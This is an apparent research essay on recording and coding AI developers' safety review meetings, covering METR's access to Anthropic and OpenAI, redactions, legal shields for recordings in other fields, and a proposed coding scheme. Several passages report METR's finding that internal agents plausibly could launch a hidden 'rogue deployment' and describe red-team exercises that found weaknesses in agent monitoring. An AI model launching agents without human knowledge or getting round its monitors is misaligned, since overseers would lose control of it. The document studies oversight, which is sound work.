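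An ethnographer would need decades to visit that many workplaces. Companies also accept interviews more readily, since the employee decides what to mention. But interviews produce self-report, with all the problems Nisbett and Wilson described. They are a good way to learn that practitioners at many companies lack some tool or get little credit for some task, but a bad way to learn whether anyone answered an objection at a meeting six weeks ago.

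No widely known study has recorded a frontier developer's safety review meetings. Developers are best placed to record them, and one could have done so without publishing anything.

Anthropic has also studied its own workforce. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August, interactive AI agents worked six hours for every hour employees worked. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. Agents also took part in Slack conversations and scheduled meetings. If agents also help prepare the evidence for a safety review, an observer who watched only the people would miss some of that work. But an agent's work, unlike a conversation at somebody's desk, often leaves a written record.

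### What METR saw in the spring

METR has had more published access to frontier developers than the academics had. Early in the year, it mostly read documents. In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the material Anthropic provided for that review included an unredacted copy of the report, which contained five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, and a draft of an internal review of the report. Anthropic also answered more than two dozen questions.

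That draft is probably the closest METR came to Anthropic's own deliberations. It could show which objections an internal reviewer wrote down, but not how colleagues replied or which objections the reviewer dropped before writing.

These reviews seem to have taken place under a nondisclosure agreement, and Anthropic seems to have had a general veto over publication. Anthropic did not ask for any specific redactions to the May review. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state the veto explicitly in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, a later review that METR began under the older terms. They worked only from the internal version of the August report. Anthropic could have blocked their review or removed any part of it, but did neither. After feedback from the company, METR clarified some wording and improved part of its methodology, but did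 not change its conclusions.

A veto can influence a review even if the company never uses it, because reviewers may leave out anything they expect the company to block. METR's harsh criticism of the 16-person staff survey in May suggests the veto didn't deter it much, but outsiders can't know what else METR might have written.

METR also ran a broader exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February and March 2026. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought (the text a model produces while working through a problem). According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the companies also shared non-public information about how they used these models. METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment",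 a group of agents running without human knowledge.

METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies then chose which non-public evidence METR could disclose but had no editorial control, according to the summary in backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*. METR could read the models' step-by-step reasoning, but there is no public sign that any of the four companies gave it a comparable record of their staff's reasoning about the models.

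In another exercise, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring and securing its agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, ran a three-week exercise on OpenAI's monitoring and also found weaknesses. Both companies gave outsiders serious access by letting them try to break safety systems. The outsiders would learn whether the systems worked, but not how staff had convinced themselves to trust them.

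### Employee-like access at Anthropic

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that frontier companies give outside evaluators ongoing access close to an employee's. He compared the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had started giving a team from METR such access.

According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company wants to be accountable for its decisions but can't publish all the information behind them, because some would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Instead, it lets evaluators see this information and publish their evidence and conclusions. Anthropic hopes evaluators will come to understand its systems as well as it does. It is also working with SecureBio and Accenture.

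Six METR employees can use Anthropic's internal tools and systems almost as freely as the company's own risk assessment team, and they have company hardware and a place to work (春夏冬, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, 2026). Anthropic can't veto what they publish (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can require them to redact certain sensitive findings (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026).

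An employee with the same tools can read a lot about a safety decision, including documents, comments and messages in any channel they can open, but can't automatically attend every meeting. A junior researcher at Anthropic presumably can't join executives' discussions about whether to release a model, and "employee-like" access need not let METR's staff join them either. But six people with desks in the building will hear things that a reviewer working from a document never would.

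### The assessment of research acceleration

The first large product of METR's time inside Anthropic was its November assessment of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The work began on 12 August, two months before the October announcement, and ended on 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff to it. They held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI.

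METR's main estimate was that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times as fast. According to Brinsa, most but not all of the team agreed with the estimate.

The main measurement behind it is an index that combines a model's scores on many benchmarks. After October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 that covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable analyses by METR gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that most of them fitted the data about equally well. Using models from all developers gave 1.4. METR thought this figure might be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make the later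 rise look too steep, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'.

METR's best guess was that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration, but it called this substantially uncertain and thought other factors had probably mattered a good deal in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not responsible. Anthropic's staff disagreed with each other about the cause. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now tried many more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

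A record of ordinary discussion would have been useful here. The two researchers were giving their own theories of why the whole company had sped up, and people are especially bad at that kind of causal explanation. In a planning meeting, the same researchers might have mentioned which experiment was waiting for compute, which was waiting for a person, and which an agent had finished overnight. A coder could count those remarks over several months. The counts would be an imperfect guide to the cause, but they would not depend on anyone's theory.

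Neither Bot Mutiny nor Brinsa mentions METR attending a meeting. METR didn't try the unreleased models for this assessment, and according to Brinsa it had not asked to. Its evidence about people came from interviews and informal Slack polls, which are both self-report, and the rest came from company records. METR found this access better than it had expected. It was enough to check the company's figures and to ask the people who produced them what the figures meant.

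### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the published assessment, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR kept the right to say that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it used that right to publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The redacted material includes important intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR also found that much of this material had several plausible interpretations, so a reader who saw it might well have drawn a different conclusion.

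Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers go faster. Brinsa quotes a similar defence from Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

On 27 November, a British parliamentary committee asked Anthropic about the redactions. A week later, White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, replied that Anthropic could not give the committee the unredacted report or the omitted information. White called this "a trade-off, and one that we continue to assess", and accepted that others would find METR's work hard to verify.

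Anthropic also controlled part of the scope. Partway through, it dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR had not reached any conclusion on this, so Anthropic was not suppressing a finding, but the public never got a figure that would have been good evidence of the company's priorities. If a researcher recorded safety reviews on similar terms, the company could end the recordings just before an awkward decision.

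Redaction would affect recordings differently from METR's data. A safety review probably contains many of the same secrets, so a company would be at least as reluctant to publish a transcript. But a count of how many objections got an answer reveals much less about how to train a model. Anthropic would find it harder to argue that this count could help a competitor, though publishing it might still be embarrassing.

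### OpenAI's embedded assessors

In November, OpenAI announced agreements with four embedded assessors, including METR. Each assessor works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

| Arrangement in 2026 | What the outsiders could examine | The company's power over publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR's exercise with four companies, February–March | Internal models and non-public information about their use | Approval of the non-public evidence, but no editorial control |
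| METR's review of Anthropic's misalignment section, published 20 October | The internal risk report | Veto and redaction, neither of which Anthropic used |
| METR's team at Anthropic, announced 15 October | Internal tools and systems, almost like the company's own risk team | No veto, but some redactions |
| METR's assessment of Anthropic's research speed, August–October | About fifteen interviews and internal data | Redaction of anything non-public, which Anthropic used heavily |
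| OpenAI's four assessors, announced in November | Material within each agreed scope | Redaction of confidential information, and requests for delay |

With four assessors, less should depend on any one person's judgement, and OpenAI would find it more awkward to shut out all four than to shut out one. But a safety review exists to combine evidence, and OpenAI could give each assessor a subject so narrow that none of them sees how the company does this. An assessor who covered only interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model, might do excellent work without learning anything about the Safety Advisory Group.

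A developer's formal power over publication doesn't reliably predict how much the public gets to read. Anthropic had a veto over the October review of its misalignment section and removed nothing. It removed much more from the November assessment, most likely because METR had seen far more sensitive material by then. Anyone with access to recorded safety reviews should expect at least as much to be removed, unless the agreement says in advance which results they can publish.

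### Is METR independent enough?

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) concludes that METR is not. It was written in September, after Amodei had compared evaluators to bank supervisors but before Anthropic announced the terms of METR's access. Bank supervisors work for the government and a bank can't ask them to leave, whereas METR's staff have no legal authority over Anthropic, which can end their access at any time.

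Gyges also argues that the two organisations are too close. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts people from AI labs. An accountant with such ties to a client might have to step aside. METR told the press that it had about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands.

METR does not take cash from AI companies for its evaluations, but it does take free tokens, the units in which the companies sell the use of their models. Gyges points out that these can be worth millions of dollars. METR has also received $10 million from a RAND Corporation programme that Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work, had paid for. Coefficient's main funders have invested in Anthropic, and Coefficient's former chief executive now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. Gyges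 suspects that everyone expected the RAND money to reach METR, but admits to having no proof.

METR has partially answered these points. It says that Anthropic did not pay for the November assessment, and that METR used the free tokens mostly for data analysis. It disclosed that one team member had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed this person's work. Anthropic says that evaluators should meet several requirements for independence, including not owning shares in the company they assess.

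The best reply is METR's record of criticising Anthropic in public. It called the February argument about automated research inadequate, suggested that the company's wording on acceleration was misleadingly firm, and told readers how much Anthropic had redacted. But this record isn't conclusive, because a reviewer who depended on the company's goodwill might publish moderate criticism and keep quiet about something that would end the arrangement. METR notes that criticising redactions could affect its future access.

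Gyges's point about revocable access is stronger than the one about friendships. Someone else can do the work if there is a conflict of interest, but Anthropic could revoke the access of any outsider it invited. The point about size is also weaker than it looks, because six people can follow one decision closely without watching thousands of employees.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), giving a personal view rather than METR's, raises a different worry that would remain even if METR were perfectly independent. There are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and companies don't make standard claims that an auditor could confirm or reject, so an evaluator has to use judgement. If the evidence stays private, other researchers can't improve on that judgement, and the field can't develop proper standards. Irene Solaiman,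 head of policy at Hugging Face, made a related point, telling TechCrunch that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes.

Coding could help a little with Cotra's problem. If METR published its definition of an unanswered objection, other people could apply it to meetings elsewhere and argue about whether it was a good one. They still couldn't check METR's counts at Anthropic without the recordings.

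### The dismissals at OpenAI

Even when a company agrees to let evaluators in, its staff may be unsure what they are allowed to tell them. On 9 October, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

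The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that what OpenAI had said about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Outsiders can't decide between these accounts without seeing what the researchers sent and which policy OpenAI applied. The company's agreement with METR the following month suggests that it had no objection to METR itself, but that doesn't help much in choosing between them. A company that welcomes an evaluator could still punish staff for telling the evaluator too much, or have a good reason to dismiss someone who shared the wrong file.

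OpenAI's account is that experienced researchers lost their jobs because they misjudged or ignored the limits on what they could share, while the researchers say it was partly for doing what they understood their work to be. Either version is a warning for anyone planning to record safety reviews, because it gives engineers a reason to say less in front of an outsider, even one the company has invited. No one has measured how many people at OpenAI reacted this way, and the letter's claim that disagreement was discouraged comes from people in a bitter dispute with the company.

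Staff who agreed to a recording would at least need the company to state in writing that the researcher may hear everything said in the meeting, including secrets mentioned by accident. Without that, an engineer who mentions an unreleased model while objecting to a test could be breaking the rules.

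## How have other fields protected recordings of sensitive work?

A company can agree in writing to let a researcher hear everything said in a safety review, but it can't guarantee that a court will never demand the recording. Aviation authorities, Arizona's courts and several hospitals have had to deal with this problem in order to record people doing sensitive work. Researchers who study grant reviewing largely avoided it by staging the meetings themselves.

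### Cockpit voice recorders

The law requires voice recorders in airline cockpits, and pilots aren't asked for their consent. In an older guidance text, ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, acknowledges that pilots may see the recorder as an invasion of privacy that other professions don't face. In return, pilots get legal limits on who can listen to the recordings.

In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) takes charge of the cockpit voice recorder after an accident. The U.S. Code's *Title 49—Transportation § 1114* bars the Board from making the audio public but requires it to publish any part of the transcript it considers relevant to the accident, at a public hearing or alongside its other factual reports. Board staff who release anything early or without permission face disciplinary action, according to the NTSB's *Cockpit Voice Recorder Handbook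 for Aviation Accident Investigation* (2019).

People who sue after a crash can sometimes get the recording itself. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 49—Transportation § 1154*, a judge may release it only after listening to it in private and deciding that the available transcripts are not enough for a fair trial. The judge must limit its use to that case and access to people who need it, and must seal it if it becomes evidence.

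This protection doesn't cover all airline safety records. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, a US magistrate found that neither a statute nor common law kept an airline's database of voluntary safety reports out of court. An AI developer's safety review is more like that database than like a cockpit recording, because Congress hasn't protected the review or the database.

Annex 13 to the international aviation convention sets the rule for other countries. The international pilots' federation, IFALPA, quotes it in its position paper *Use of Flight Recorders* (2023). A country may use cockpit recordings only to investigate accidents and incidents, unless a designated authority decides that the case for disclosure outweighs the likely harm to current and future investigations. ICAO training slides add that the authority must first be satisfied that the recording is necessary to establish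 an important fact. Investigators may include passages in their final report only if they are relevant to the analysis, as The Irish Times' *Use of air crash transcripts must be 'pertinent' to investigation* explains.

Each country has to put these limits into its own law, and many haven't. SKYbrary (2020), an aviation safety site, puts worldwide implementation at 49 percent. IFALPA complains that recordings have ended up in the media and in lawsuits, and it wants to abolish the exception to the Annex 13 rule. It also wants legislation and an agreement between pilots and airlines, because pilots worry about their employers as well as the courts.

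The usual argument for these limits is that people will be less open without them. The Flight Safety Foundation reports that a Canadian judge saw no evidence that disclosure would discourage pilots from talking in the cockpit. The judge may be right, since two pilots can hardly fly an airliner without talking. But an engineer in a safety review can easily keep quiet, and the Federal Reserve's rate-setters changed how they talked once they expected the public to read their words.

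### Civil juries in Arizona

In 1954, researchers from the University of Chicago recorded juries in Wichita, Kansas, with the judges' approval but without telling the jurors. After a public outcry, Congress made it a crime to record a federal jury's deliberations.

Arizona's state courts were more open to recording four decades later. They had begun letting civil jurors discuss the evidence during a trial and wanted to know the effect. A 1998 order from the state's supreme court allowed Diamond, Vidmar and colleagues to film 50 civil trials in Tucson, including the juries' discussions and deliberations, for *Juror Discussions During Civil Trials*.

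The judge, the jurors, the lawyers and both sides in the case all had to agree to the recording. More than 95 percent of jurors did, but lawyers and litigants refused so often that only 22 percent of otherwise eligible trials were included. Lawyers in medical malpractice cases, which often involve large damages, were especially reluctant. An AI developer is in much the same position as those litigants, because it still faces the consequences of the decision after the other participants' involvement ends.

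The court order limited the tapes to research and education. Neither side could obtain them, use them as evidence or cite them on appeal. Without that rule, a losing party could have asked for the tape to look for jury misconduct. The researchers altered details in their publications to disguise the cases, according to the American Bar Foundation's *Researching Law* (2007). The ABA Journal's *A Peek into the Jury Room* reports that they agreed nobody else would ever see the tapes, so no outsider can check their coding.

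Jurors could discuss the evidence during the trial only when all of them were in the room. In an earlier study that relied on questionnaires, jurors in 31 percent of the juries admitted to informal discussions that broke this rule, but the questionnaires couldn't show how much they had talked. Diamond and colleagues divided the jury-room recordings into ten-minute periods and found that jurors discussed the case without everyone present in 28 percent of the periods when somebody was missing. Some of these conversations were trivial, but in one, jurors worked through the experts' conflicting accounts of a car crash.

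For comparison, judges told some juries not to discuss the case before deliberating. Afterwards, 31 percent of these jurors reported discussions in the jury room. On the tapes, somebody mentioned the case in 8 of the 12 juries, though only once in three of those 8. Diamond and colleagues conclude that the jurors under-reported these discussions. The two figures are hard to compare, because one counts jurors and the other counts juries, and a juror may have missed a brief remark.

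Jurors were candid despite the cameras. They made fun of one litigant's weight and suspected a judge of balancing a chequebook during testimony. The legal protection may have helped them speak freely, but every filmed jury had it, so the study can't show how much.

The tapes also helped the researchers answer questions they hadn't started with. In *Juror Questions During Trial*, Diamond, Rose and colleagues (2006) used the tapes to interpret 829 written questions that jurors had submitted during the trials. One juror asked "How tall is Mr. X?", which makes sense only if you know that an expert had used Mr. X as a model for the plaintiff.

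In 2022, the Arizona Supreme Court allowed filming for a different purpose, a documentary about criminal juries, provided that the jurors, lawyers and parties all signed a consent form.

### Operating-room recorders

Some hospitals record entire operations with the OR Black Box, a system that captures video, sound and the patient's vital signs. Stanford blurs faces, distorts voices and deletes the recordings after 30 days, according to *'Black boxes' in Stanford Hospital operating rooms aid training and safety* (Bai, 2022). The system's inventor, Teodor Grantcharov, says the recordings show that clinicians often overestimate how well they follow the surgical safety checklist. *The OR black box in urology* (2026) reports that such monitoring is still rare in routine surgery.

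Administrators can still see the room, the time and the patient's record number for a blurred recording until the system deletes it, according to MIT Technology Review's *What using artificial intelligence to help monitor surgery can teach us*. Anyone with those details and the staff rota could work out who was operating.

Hospitals differ in how they handle consent to recording operations. For observational studies that collect no personal identifiers, a hospital in Ottawa assumes that patients and staff consent unless they object, according to *Implementation of the Operating Room Black Box Research Program* (Boet, Etherington and colleagues, 2021). They have four chances to opt out, the last of them up to 48 hours after the operation. Clinicians interviewed before the hospital installed the system worried most about confidentiality and legal trouble, and the hospital used the interviews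 to plan an information campaign. In Amsterdam, patients gave consent, and the hospital sent encrypted recordings without personal identifiers to a contractor in Canada, according to *Implementing structured team debriefing using a Black Box in the operating room*.

American hospitals may have more legal protection under the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005. The law lets a hospital send information about errors and risks to a patient safety organization, a federally listed body that analyses such reports. The U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare § 299b–21* defines the protected material to include analyses and statements the hospital prepares for this purpose, and the deliberations of its own reporting system. It excludes medical records and anything the hospital keeps separately for other reasons.

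The protection is strong where it applies. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare § 299b–22*, an injured patient can't obtain the material or use it in court. A criminal court can obtain and use it only after a judge privately finds that it contains evidence of a crime, matters to the case and isn't reasonably available elsewhere. The protection usually continues when the material passes to someone else. Anyone who knowingly or recklessly reveals identifiable material can be fined up to $10,000 each time, but hospitals can share versions that don't identify anyone. A hospital can't punish staff who report in good faith.

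Nobody knows for certain whether this law covers operating-room recordings. Mary Hawn, Stanford's chair of surgery, believes it does, according to the Association of American Medical Colleges' essay *Why every operating room needs a black box*. But as far as she knows, no one has tried to use Stanford's recordings in a lawsuit. Melissa Goldman, a health lawyer quoted in Relias Media's *Black boxes are similar to birth videos and other taped recordings*, says that patients can sometimes obtain surgical videos, depending on the hospital's policies, and sees no reason to treat black boxes differently. Stanford also uses its recordings to train residents and reduce delays, so a patient's lawyers could argue that the hospital would have made them anyway. Deleting recordings after 30 days may protect staff more than the law does, because few patients sue that quickly.

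Some courts have also narrowed the law. The Hospitalist reports that Florida's supreme court refused to protect safety records that state law required hospitals to keep. According to the law firm Mitchell Williams, the existence of such a requirement is now the most common argument for forcing disclosure. *An Uncertain Privilege Is No Privilege At All* (Faben, Melamed and Stoltzfus Nankerville, 2024) argues that courts have misunderstood the law. Even if that is right, a nurse has to decide whether to speak up before knowing how an appeal will turn out.

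### Staged grant panels

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funds medical research on the advice of panels of scientists, who discuss and score applications in private. Elizabeth Pier and colleagues wanted to study these discussions but couldn't record the real meetings. Instead, they recruited experienced NIH reviewers, gave them applications that the NIH had recently reviewed, and filmed four panels that followed the official procedure. Reviewers wrote critiques and gave preliminary scores on their own, then met as a panel to discuss the applications and score them again.

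*Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (Pier et al., 2018) compared 43 reviewers' individual judgements of 25 applications and found no agreement about which were better. A score depended more on who reviewed the application than on the research it proposed. Reviewers also differed in how they converted a given number of strengths and weaknesses into a score.

An earlier paper on the same project, *"Your comments are meaner than your score"* (2017), examined the discussions. After talking, members of a panel agreed more with each other, but the panels agreed less with one another. In the videos, reviewers questioned whether a colleague's score matched the colleague's criticisms, as in the title, and these exchanges influenced the scores each panel settled on.

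Recordings of real panels could hardly have shown this, because the NIH normally sends an application to only one panel at a time. Safety reviewers who agree with each other may likewise have reached a conclusion that other qualified staff would have rejected. A developer could test for this by giving several groups the same evidence from a past review.

The results probably exaggerate the disagreement among reviewers. All 25 applications had eventually won funding, so the reviewers were comparing only good proposals. The panels were also staged, so nobody gained or lost a grant. That made them easier to record, but they can't show how people behave when a colleague's project or a product launch depends on the result.

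### Consent and control at an AI developer

The table compares these arrangements with a safety review that a company and a researcher simply agree to record.

| Recording | Who consents | Who holds it | What they may publish | What a court can obtain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US cockpit | Nobody; the law requires it | The safety board, after an accident | Relevant parts of the transcript | The audio, if a fair trial requires it |
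| Arizona jury | Judge, jurors, lawyers and parties | The researchers | Findings and disguised excerpts | Nothing, under the court's order |
| Operating room | Varies; staff and patients can opt out in Ottawa | The hospital or a contractor | Findings that identify nobody | Unsettled in the US |
| Staged grant panel | The participants | The researchers | Findings and anonymous excerpts | No special shield, but no real decision to sue over |
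| AI safety review | Everyone in the meeting | Whoever the contract names | Whatever the contract allows | Anything relevant that no privilege covers |

OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters in San Francisco, and California makes it a crime to record a confidential conversation without the consent of everyone in it. Offenders risk a fine and up to a year in jail, and the people they recorded can sue them. A clear announcement is usually enough, because people who stay and talk after hearing it have generally consented. But if one person refuses, the researcher has to switch off the recorder or the company has to hold the meeting without that person, who may be the only one who understands a test.

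It is harder to make sure consent is voluntary. Arizona jurors who didn't want to be filmed went to another trial, but an engineer who refuses may have to explain the refusal to a manager who has already agreed.

### What a lawsuit could reach

In a US civil case, each side can demand material that is relevant and proportionate to the dispute. If a model harms someone, a recording of staff arguing about whether it was safe would probably qualify, as would the transcript and the researcher's notes. Safety decisions have already come up in court, for example when the chair of OpenAI's board safety committee testified in Musk v. Altman.

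Routine deletion would offer less protection at an AI company than it does at Stanford. Once a company expects a lawsuit, it has to preserve relevant evidence. In May 2025, a federal court hearing the New York Times's copyright case ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, including ones that users had deleted. The order applied for several months, regardless of what OpenAI had told its users. A company that is constantly being sued may find it hard to delete recordings of its safety reviews on any fixed schedule.

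Lawyer-client privilege would do little to protect recordings of safety reviews. It covers confidential communication for the purpose of legal advice, so engineers can't make an ordinary discussion of test results privileged by inviting a lawyer. If a lawyer does give advice in the meeting, the presence of an outside researcher will usually destroy the privilege, so a company that relied on privilege to protect its reviews would have a good reason to keep researchers out. The lawyers could hire the researcher to assist them, but publishing the results might then forfeit the protection.

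Companies have also asked courts to recognise a general privilege for honest self-criticism. In Dowling v. American Hawaii Cruises (1992), an injured seaman wanted the minutes of the shipping company's safety committee. The federal appeals court that covers California refused to protect routine safety reviews held before an accident, reasoning that companies have plenty of other incentives to conduct them. California's state courts can't create a new privilege, because state law leaves that to the legislature.

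Judges often order companies to disclose trade secrets in court cases, but restrict who may see them. Outside court, trade secrets are a strong reason to control what a researcher publishes, and Anthropic used a similar concern to justify its redactions of METR's work. A company can share a secret with a researcher under a confidentiality agreement without losing its legal rights, but it can't make the information secret again once the researcher has published it.

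### The new AI laws

*Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) summarises the two main sets of rules, California's SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice, both from 2025. The Code explains how developers can comply with the EU's AI Act, and its enforcement was due to begin in August 2026. Under SB 53, large developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, or pay up to $1 million per violation. They must also report serious incidents to the state and regularly send it summaries of the risks from using their models internally. Companies that sign the Code commit to investigating the causes of incidents, keeping the documentation for at least five years and letting staff challenge decisions about risk.

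Neither set of rules requires a company to record its safety reviews or protects a recording from being demanded in a lawsuit. SB 53 exempts the state's copies of incident reports and risk summaries from public-records requests. A journalist can't get them that way, but an injured person's lawyers can still ask the company for its own copies.

SB 53 may make companies less willing to record. It prohibits false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and a recording could show an engineer disputing a claim that the company later published. Regulators and the public would benefit from that evidence, but the company's lawyers would see it as a reason not to record.

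Legislators could require recordings, but the Florida ruling suggests that the same law should protect them. Otherwise, a court might decide that a record made to satisfy a regulator isn't a confidential safety discussion.

SB 53 gives some protection to the people in the meeting. A developer can't punish staff responsible for assessing risk for telling a manager or the authorities about what they reasonably believe is a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. An engineer's warning that a model could help someone build a biological weapon may well qualify. But most objections in a safety review are likely to be more like a doubt that a test ran for long enough, which the law probably doesn't cover.

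### What a contract can promise

A contract binds only the people and organisations that sign it. It can bar managers from hearing the recordings, forbid their use in decisions about pay or promotion, and let the researcher publish agreed counts without the company's approval. It can also give employees the right to sue if the company breaks the contract.

Such promises need to cover awkward cases in advance. Stanford told its staff it would not use recordings for personnel decisions, but Hawn admits the hospital is still working out what to do if a recording shows somebody speaking inappropriately to a colleague. Some promises are also unlawful. Under SB 53, no contract can stop risk staff from reporting a catastrophic danger to the authorities, so a recording agreement can't guarantee complete confidentiality.

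A contract can make the recording harder for a plaintiff to get by giving the researcher the only copy and the company no right to demand it, because courts can order a company to produce what it possesses or controls. The plaintiff could still subpoena the researcher. Boston College promised former members of Northern Irish paramilitary groups that their recorded interviews would stay sealed until they died, but from 2011, British police investigating a murder used the American courts to obtain some of the tapes.

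Only a law, or a court order with legal force like Arizona's, can bind people who never signed an agreement. An existing US law may help, because it lets the Department of Health and Human Services issue certificates of confidentiality, which prevent courts from forcing researchers to reveal identifiable, sensitive information about the people they study. Researchers with federal funding can get one for many kinds of behavioural research, and others can apply. It is unclear whether the department would issue one for a study of AI companies. Even if it did, the certificate would protect the engineers' identities but not the company's secrets, and it would not cover a copy that the company kept.

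Broader protection would need new legislation, and the patient safety law is the obvious model. It shields the discussion of an error but leaves the medical record available, so an injured patient can still find out what the surgeon did. An equivalent law for AI could shield the safety review but leave the test results available. But it could disadvantage injured people more than the patient safety law does, because they may also need to prove what the company knew before it released the model, and the safety review could be the best evidence of that.

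## How could AI safety review meetings be recorded and coded?

If an AI developer signs such a contract and everyone in its safety reviews agrees to be recorded, the researcher has to decide what to listen for. Nobody has tried the study proposed here. Its methods come from the research on engineers, but its codes, example and workload estimates are first guesses that a pilot would have to correct.

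### Three questions

The study would last about a year at one company and cover every model reviewed in that time, so that the company couldn't choose which reviews to show. Researchers would examine whether objections get an answer, whether the evidence staff discuss matches the evidence the company publishes, and whether staff reinterpret a threshold once they know the result.

An objection would count as answered only if somebody addressed its content or acted on it. If an engineer says a test was too short, the reply "we don't have time for a longer one" would not count, because it explains why nobody will fix the problem but the test may still have been too short. The group might also postpone the objection or move on without answering it. The researcher would have to follow postponed objections after the meeting. The shuttle inquiries make this possible for a few of the objections raised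 at NASA.

To compare the discussion with the published report, the researcher would list every result mentioned in a meeting and every result in the report. Some differences would be harmless, since a company may withhold a result that could help an attacker, and staff may not discuss a result because they have all read it. The researcher would mainly want to know whether the results missing from the report were more alarming than the ones in it.

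Research on the Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee offers a precedent. In *GPT Deciphering Fedspeak*, Peskoff, Wachspress and colleagues (2024) used the language model GPT-4 to judge whether each speaker in the transcripts from 1994 to 2016 leaned towards higher or lower interest rates. They scored the sentences of the committee's short public statements in the same way. They counted a document as containing dissent if it had at least one score on each side. Dissent appeared in 82 percent of the transcripts and 47 percent of the statements. When a statement showed no dissent, the transcript of the same meeting did more than 69 percent of the time.

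This measure is generous because two members can lean in different directions without objecting to anything, and a transcript of over 100 pages is more likely to include both leanings than a one-page statement is. A list of specific results would take more work but be easier to interpret.

To answer the question about thresholds, the researcher needs to know when people first saw the result, which may be before the meeting. Christensen interviewed one of the engineers before each meeting about the state of the project and the day's topics, and a similar interview could establish who had already seen the scores. The researcher would also need a dated copy of the test plan. Staff can have good reasons to rethink a threshold after seeing a result, since the result sometimes shows that the test measured the wrong thing. It would be more worrying if they rethought the threshold mainly when a model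 had crossed it, and usually concluded that the model hadn't really crossed it.

### Twelve codes

| Level | Code | When a coder uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | Evidence | People discuss what a test or other source shows |
| Topic | Threshold | People discuss what a limit in the company's policy means |
| Topic | Decision | People discuss what the company should do |
| Exchange | Answered | Someone addresses the content of an objection or acts on it |
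| Exchange | Deferred | People agree to deal with an objection later |
| Exchange | Dropped | The discussion moves on without either |
| Move | Report | The speaker states a result or another fact |
| Move | Interpret | The speaker says what a threshold means or how to count a result towards it |
| Move | Object | The speaker says that evidence, an interpretation or a plan is inadequate |
| Move | Reply | The speaker responds to an objection |
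| Move | Propose | The speaker suggests a test, a safeguard or a decision |
| Move | Accept | The speaker explicitly agrees |

The coder labels anything else "other" and gives no exchange code to an exchange without an objection. The coder also notes each speaker's role and, as in D'Astous and colleagues' scheme, which earlier move a remark responds to. For every "report", the coder writes down the test and the result. These entries form the list to compare with the published document.

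The scheme doesn't distinguish good replies from bad ones, because two coders would rarely agree on that unless they were experts in the test. It also ignores tone, except where tone shows whether somebody has agreed.

### An invented example

A company's policy requires stronger safeguards once a model can break into a well-defended computer network without human help. Before the test, staff wrote in their plan that success in 2 of 20 attempts on a simulated network would count as having this ability. The tester who ran the attempts, a security engineer, a policy lead and the chair are now meeting to discuss the result.

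| Move | What happens | Topic | Code | Responds to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The tester says that the model broke in on 3 of 20 attempts | Evidence | Report | |
| 2 | The security engineer says that the two-hour limit was too short, because the model was still making progress when time ran out | Evidence | Object | 1 |
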